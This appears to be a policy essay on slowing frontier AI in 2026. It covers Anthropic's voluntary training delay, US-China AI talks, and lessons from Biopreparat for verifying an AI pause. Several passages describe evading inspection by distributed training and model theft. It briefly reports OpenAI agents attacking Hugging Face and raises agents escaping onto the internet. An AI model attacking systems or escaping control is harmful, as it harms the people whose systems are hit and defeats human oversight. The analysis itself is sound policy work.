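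1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting evaluators in, and did so without waiting for anyone else. A company that does this gives up some secrecy and convenience, but the step does not by itself slow its work. Limits on progress would slow it, and Amodei left those to agreement with others. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips away from China, so that China could not use a slowdown to overtake it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

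OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who runs a competing company, endorsed the essay but doubted that research itself would slow. He thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

By December the evaluators had started work, but thezvi judged in a blog commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that they lacked the full access the companies had promised. The companies had trade secrets to protect, the same concern that led Pfizer to object to Russian inspectors in 1994.

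The second step may be illegal, because a court might treat competitors who agree among themselves to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. The legal risk is one reason Amodei wants the government to require the slowdown.

### Six weeks in November

On November 30 Amodei announced in a sequel that Anthropic was now slowing down modestly on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better methods for making it behave as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

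Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the wait to grow over time.

He wanted the law to require more than he was willing to do alone. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants legislation to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period. The six-week delay is about a ninth to a seventeenth of the extra year or two that he thought would make a real difference. It probably gains less than six weeks of safety, because Anthropic continued smaller experiments that will make up part of the lost time. These figures give a rough idea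 of how far a leading company thinks it can hold back on its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The industry would raise the limit as safety methods improved. They wanted common rules because otherwise careful companies would lose to reckless ones. UA.News notes that they did not explain what the government's role should be or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

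### Doubts about the motives

Critics pointed out that a slowdown would suit Anthropic, which was proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar point in June in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), after Anthropic had called on laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their work. Days before, Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering that valued it at close to a trillion dollars.

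Anthropic's share price gives a little evidence about how much the delay hurt the company. Anthropic went public on November 19, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other good news arrived that day, including a favorable broker's report, so the rise does not prove much. But investors evidently did not think six weeks would lose Anthropic the race.

People on the other side have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who runs the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman, and his company earned its money from the construction that a slowdown would reduce. Nixon also had convenient reasons for giving up biological weapons, but his advisers' judgment of the weapons' value was largely correct. Amodei's claims about AI likewise need to be judged separately from his interests.

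### Why some people would start anyway

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the most direct reply to the fear of China. The group's plan for 2040 puts an international agreement before serious regulation at home, but this essay suggests that the United States might do well to regulate first and then seek an agreement. An American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. If that is right, China would match part of any American delay even without an agreement.

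It is uncertain how much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, and American companies fear outright theft, but Chinese engineers also make advances of their own. Any slowdown in China caused by American restraint would also shrink as China caught up, when the United States would need it most.

Amodei's argument relies on companies following one another's example. He reports that when Anthropic recruits people who admire one of its safety practices, it asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, although admitting evaluators is easier to copy than delaying. The effect works through hiring, customers and the press, so it is unlikely to influence Chinese companies much.

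The blogger thezvi argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by other means, such as chip controls. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would favor a complete pause if everyone joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only to pausing first or to pausing at all, which his essays don't distinguish.

Fewer politicians have been willing to ignore the rival. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and the words VOA quotes include no condition about China. Public opinion might support some kind of slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it too slow. josefely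 sympathizes with the 64 percent but wrote the essay partly to explain why a slowdown by one side would fail.

Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position between these in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare for a slowdown and to avoid measures that put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. They would extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing the risks. The United States would then develop AI faster now so that it could slow down later, and China could easily take the American speed-up as a reason to go faster too.

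### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. On September 25 the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology.

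The channel could still be useful. If runaway agents from one country broke into the other's power grid or government computers, each government would need a way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times reported that one investor had asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the line. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

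After the November meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so the public has only his description of a spoken promise. Neither country has agreed to limit what it builds. The arrangement resembles Article V of the 1972 treaty, which requires the parties to consult, but it has no equivalent of Article I, which bans the weapons themselves.

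Beijing did not welcome Amodei's plan either. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. The complaint is self-serving, but Amodei does want to cooperate with China while continuing to restrict the chips it can buy. Chinese officials have little reason to see American restraint on those terms as a concession.

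### Biopreparat in the AI debate

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arrangements: the agency that inspects nuclear plants, the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the chemical weapons inspectorate, a voluntary system of export controls and the BWC. It describes the purpose, powers and decision-making of each, along with a case of suspected cheating. It calls the Soviet Biopreparat program the most significant violation of the BWC and attributes its long concealment to the treaty's lack of verification. The paper concludes that an AI agreement would need strong means of checking compliance.

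Parts of their account of the Soviet program are too confident. They write that the Soviet Union prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles, but this claim rests on statements like Alibek's that historians have not been able to confirm. They also say the program came to light only after Pasechnik's defection in 1989, although the American government had publicly accused Moscow five years earlier.

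Their other cases support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from the BWC. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed it. Syria used chemical weapons after joining a treaty with inspectors, and Russia stopped admitting American inspectors to its nuclear sites. Inspections helped establish who was cheating, but they did not reliably prevent cheating or lead to punishment. Moscow would probably have refused inspections in 1972.

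Wasil and colleagues write about agreements and do not discuss Nixon's 1969 decision. The United States made that decision alone, which makes it closer to the question Anthropic and the American government have been arguing over.

People in the 2026 dispute tend to compare AI to nuclear technology. Gao likened self-improving AI to a runaway chain reaction, another signatory of the employees' letter compared AI to splitting the atom, and Amodei compared his waiting period to the control rods in a reactor. When Amodei's November essay mentions biological weapons, it means weapons that someone might build with AI's help. Trump connected AI with the BWC in his 2025 United Nations speech, but only as a way to check compliance with the treaty.

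## How far the biological weapons case applies to AI

Nixon could easily give up biological weapons because they were worth little to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could go on making them because its plants looked like ordinary industry. AI is far more valuable than anthrax was, so a country that holds back gives up more. AI also depends on large, unusual buildings, so cheating is harder to hide, at least for now.

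### What holding back would cost

The whole American biological program cost $36.4 million in 1969 and had no customers. In June 2026 a planned share offering reportedly valued Anthropic alone at close to a trillion dollars.

The risks people take to get AI hardware are another sign of its value. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing other chips.) American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

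AI also has real military value. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that the leading models now give a tactical advantage, especially in cyber operations, and so are worth stealing. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, procurement records show that the Chinese military is buying models trained on American chips or distilled from American models, meaning taught to imitate their output.

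AI companies would give up less in a pause than Nixon did. He destroyed the weapons stocks and gave away the laboratories, whereas a company that stops training better models can keep selling the ones it has. It gives up the improvements it would have made, so its loss depends mostly on how long the pause lasts.

Some AI abilities also have more in common with biological weapons than with the rest of AI. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous microbe would add almost nothing to American power and a good deal to that of terrorists and poor states. Nixon's advisers argued that a rich country gains when cheap weapons of mass destruction stay rare, and the same argument applies almost unchanged to such a model. A government could forbid its companies to offer such help regardless of what China does.

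The value of AI also gives a rival more reason to cheat. A cheater could not gain all of that value, because a secret model cannot be sold to the public. But spies, hackers and weapons designers could still use the model, or it could help to build a better one.

### What would fill the gap

In 1969 the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It could still threaten nuclear retaliation for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, if it knew who was responsible. But nobody would believe such a threat over stolen designs, lost markets or a covert break-in at a ministry, and these are the more likely results of falling behind in AI. An AI system that could disable the computers controlling nuclear forces might also weaken the deterrent.

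The substitute usually proposed is a lead in compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes export controls as one half of a strategy and building more capacity at home as the other. It notes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and that by 2030 a single leading model might need millions. If so, a country with many more chips could stop for a while and still catch up afterward.

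Smuggling and licensed sales are eroding that advantage. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Washington has also licensed sales of a fairly advanced chip, the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that officials will find it hard to audit the license conditions once the chips are in China.

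A country that paused could also rely on starting again quickly, as General Wheeler wanted to do by keeping the plant at Pine Bluff. An AI company that pauses keeps its chips and engineers and could probably resume within weeks, which is a better fallback than the United States had after 1970. But a rival can do the same. If both sides keep adding chips during a pause and it then collapses, they will start racing again with far more compute than before.

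A country that had paused could also threaten to sabotage the data centers of a rival that had not. The study behind TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on one component of a data center that would have shut the whole site for months if it had worked. Nobody could have threatened Biopreparat's laboratories in this way before 1989, because nobody outside knew what most of them were. But the rival could make the same threat, and a government might treat sabotage of its most valuable industry as an act of war.

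### What an outsider can see

A fermenter that makes anthrax looks like one that makes vaccine and can fit in a building the size of a garage, whereas a leading AI model needs a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how the signs of a computing site get weaker as the site gets smaller. The main sign is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

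| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-meter container |

The threshold of about 10 megawatts comes from a single test of software for finding data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies presumably do better than a researcher with public images.

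Chips are also easier to account for than microbes. A laboratory can regrow a bacterium from a small culture, but chips must be manufactured, and few companies can do the key steps. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators used import records to expose Iraq's biological program, and they could account for AI chips in a similar way, with much better records.

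Epoch AI has already tried to trace the world's advanced chips. Of about 20.2 million, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It could match only 15 percent to a particular building, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

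Most proposals start with the chips. Inspectors at the few factories that make them would record each new chip and follow it through packaging and shipping to a data center on an agreed list. Each country would also declare the chips it already had. If the parties could not track a factory's output, they would close the factory.

Other states would then look for data centers missing from the list. They could use satellites, aircraft where they had permission to fly, and electricity records, which would show a data center drawing about the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Suppliers of cooling equipment and transformers could report large orders.

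At the listed sites, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing without reading the owners' secrets. They could install sealed cameras and meters for power and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of a company's declared work on other chips and check whether the results matched. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines a cruder method, which is to remove the fast connections between chips. This would slow training and leave ordinary service mostly intact, because chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions exchange little. Governments could remove the connections securely with a year's preparation.

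Informants would matter as much as monitoring equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find a secret project. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in California that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to informants and their families. Nobody had promised Pasechnik anything, and he had to wait for a trip to Paris before he could defect.

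The cost seems bearable. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040, called Plan A, relies on most of these methods. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the first monitoring equipment at single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

Nuclear arms control gives some reason for confidence in inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, which caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed secret sites because their inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. However, a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in this record. No violation of the BWC had been proven by 1985 either, although the secret Soviet program was under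 way.

### What would weaken the checks

The checks depend on dangerous work needing a great many chips, and the number needed is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, computing that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 12 in five years, close to the limit of what the satellite software could find. Better training methods further reduce the amount of computing needed.

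Research needs much less hardware than training does. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of the techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, too little hardware for inspectors to find. But many ideas that succeed in small tests fail at full scale, so a cheater would eventually need a large cluster. If the only large clusters were under inspection, inspectors could check the training code there for unpublished methods, which would suggest secret research elsewhere.

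A cheater might instead spread the work over many small sites. Newer methods let distant chips train one model while exchanging much less data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that this would make searches for hidden sites less useful, but expects chip records and whistleblowers to work as well as before. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a scattered operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI has campaigned for such a pause, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, a project with a hundred sites would need guards, electricians and delivery drivers at each one. The Soviet Union kept dozens of sites secret in a country where workers could not travel or talk freely, and few other governments could do the same.

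The most serious weakness is that a trained model is a file that can be copied. A thief can use it without owning the chips that trained it, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The study that TIME reported also describes an attack on an American company's data center in which attackers stole intellectual property. Scher doubts that any company's security would withstand a determined state. A pause could help the thief, because the best model would stay the best for longer. Nixon's renunciation carried no such risk, because the Soviet Union could not use the anthrax that the Army destroyed.

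AI may also leave fewer people who could expose a secret program. The Soviet program could not run without scientists like Pasechnik and Alibek, who exposed it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills that matter to the most advanced research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips and a stolen model but hardly any scientists.

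### How long a secret project would need

Western governments suspected the Soviet program for about ten years before they had a witness, and they needed about another year to get inspectors into four institutes. The delay did limited damage because the weapons improved slowly and there was no war.

Chip smuggling to China is a modern test of how fast outsiders notice violations, and they learned of it within a year or two. Journalists had found dozens of dealers in banned chips by the summer of 2024. The Supermicro indictment, which concerns servers that reached China in April and May 2025, was public within a year. But Epoch AI's best guess is that outsiders have detected only about a quarter of the smuggling, and the reports seldom show where the chips are now.

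Whether a year or two is soon enough depends on how much a hidden project could do in that time. The most optimistic estimate comes from Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The post estimates that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would give inspectors and spies that long to find it.

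This estimate looks unreliable. Smugglers have probably taken about 3 percent of the world's chips to China already, twice the share estimated to stay hidden under the plan. China might declare most of those, but it would have little reason to declare chips that nobody else has a record of. Even 1.5 percent is a lot of chips, roughly 300,000 H100s today. That is nearly half of what Elon Musk's company xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025.

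The estimate of a decade therefore depends on keeping the hidden project short of new chips and new ideas while the open world advances under supervision. A complete freeze would stop that advance, which would make a small secret project matter more. The estimate also depends on starting early. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the time a secret project needs might shrink from a decade to a year or less, and inspectors who needed a year to notice missing chips would then be too late.

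### Who suffers from an accident

The accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and it was the first physical evidence that outsiders had, but it did not stop the program.

Accidents with AI agents spread further than a leak like the one at Sverdlovsk, so they are harder to hide. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, which had its own computers to examine and no reason to keep quiet. The KGB was able to confiscate Sverdlovsk's hospital records. A government whose agents escaped onto the internet could not do the same with the evidence, because much of it would be on other people's machines.

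A secret project could avoid this by keeping its systems off the internet, though that would limit what they could do. Its accidents would then stay inside the building, as most Soviet laboratory infections did. It would probably have more accidents, however, because it could not ask outsiders to test its safeguards. It also could not warn other laboratories about a fault, just as the Soviet army did not tell Sverdlovsk's doctors what had escaped.

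Accidents seem to deter people who have to answer for them in public. The Soviet officers answered to nobody outside the program, but Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for changing his mind about the pace of development.

An accident with a very capable AI system might harm every country, including those that had held back. Most Soviet biological accidents would not have reached the United States, though a contagious disease such as smallpox might have. Neither the United States nor China could avoid the effects of an AI system that escaped control in the other country. A country that pauses alone therefore removes only its own share of the danger. But a government that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to be careful, which Soviet leaders lacked. It may still decide that its own engineers are careful enough.

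### One pause measured against two baselines

The two baselines used to judge Nixon's decision can also measure a pause in AI, again with invented numbers.

Suppose the United States forbids its companies to train more capable models for a year. The country would lose 1,000 units if AI caused a disaster, 5 units in benefits if it went a year without better models, and 15 units if China got ahead. The chance of a disaster is 4 percent if both countries continue, 3 percent if only the United States stops, and 2 percent if both stop. Some risk remains even if both stop, because existing models stay in use. In the last row, both countries have agreed to stop and inspections are under way, but China still runs a small secret project, which raises the chance of disaster to 2.2 percent and gives China a small advantage.

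| What happens | Expected loss from disaster | Falling behind | Lost benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both pause | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| United States pauses alone | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Verified pause, China cheats a little | 22 | 1 | 5 | 28 |

If the United States pauses alone, it ends up 25 worse off than if both had paused and 10 worse off than if neither had. When it gave up biological weapons alone, it ended up slightly better off than if neither side had given them up. The difference is that falling behind in AI does some harm, while going without anthrax did almost none.

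The result could easily change under different assumptions. The United States would break even by pausing alone if it lost 5 units from falling behind rather than 15, as it might if its lead were longer than the pause. Pausing alone would also do better if China slowed down because it had fewer new American models to learn from. If that cut the chance of disaster to 2.5 percent, the United States could lose up to 10 units to China and still break even.

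The chance of disaster matters more than anything else in the table. If every such chance were ten times smaller, even a perfectly kept mutual pause would be a mistake, with a loss of 7 units against 4 for carrying on. Pausing alone would be clearly right if they were ten times larger, with a loss of 320 units against 400 for carrying on. Much of the disagreement over whether to slow down is about how likely disaster is, and the history of Biopreparat has no bearing on that.

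If the other side cheats under the verified agreement, the United States is only 3 units worse off than under full compliance, and still 12 units better off than if both had carried on. So an agreement can be worth having even if the other side breaks it, as long as inspections keep the violation small. The BWC had nothing to keep the Soviet violation small, and the program grew to about 65,000 people.

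### Pausing alone and pausing by agreement

A country can pause AI development alone without permission or inspectors, and it can resume whenever it likes. A president could have reversed Nixon's 1969 order in the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention was harder to leave, because a president would have had to justify withdrawal in public. A later president could end an AI pause more easily if it were only national policy, so a mistaken pause would probably do less harm. But because it would be easier to end, it would also be less convincing to a rival.

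The American neglect of biological defense after 1969 suggests that a country should maintain its defenses while it holds back. A government that unilaterally paused AI training would need to keep paying for computer security, protection against theft of its models, and intelligence on foreign data centers. None of this requires a more capable model, and all of it would be useful whether or not its rivals slowed down.

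An agreement could achieve much more, but only if both governments allow the checks, and the signs are mixed. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Inspectors would want both features. China might prefer chips and monitors that both sides had designed together. According to Astral Codex Ten, Beijing would also probably see some merit in a deal, because a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. Washington would have reason to hesitate, because it would give up its lead.

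Military systems would be even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable methods exist for many kinds of AI activity, but describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. An article in War on the Rocks draws a similar lesson from the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests. An AI agreement might likewise cover the giant data centers and leave out everything that is hard to see.

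Baker's history suggests that this would still be a useful start, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The two powers let inspectors see their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But those inspection systems had decades to develop. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also proposes to build up in stages, and it concedes that nobody will adopt all of it soon. If AI research speeds up as much as Amodei fears, a system that takes ten years to mature may not be ready when it is most needed.

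Catching a cheater would not guarantee a response either. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow the discovery of a hidden data center. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a short-notice inspection that the suspect cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Yeltsin's admission in 1992 also brought no penalty.
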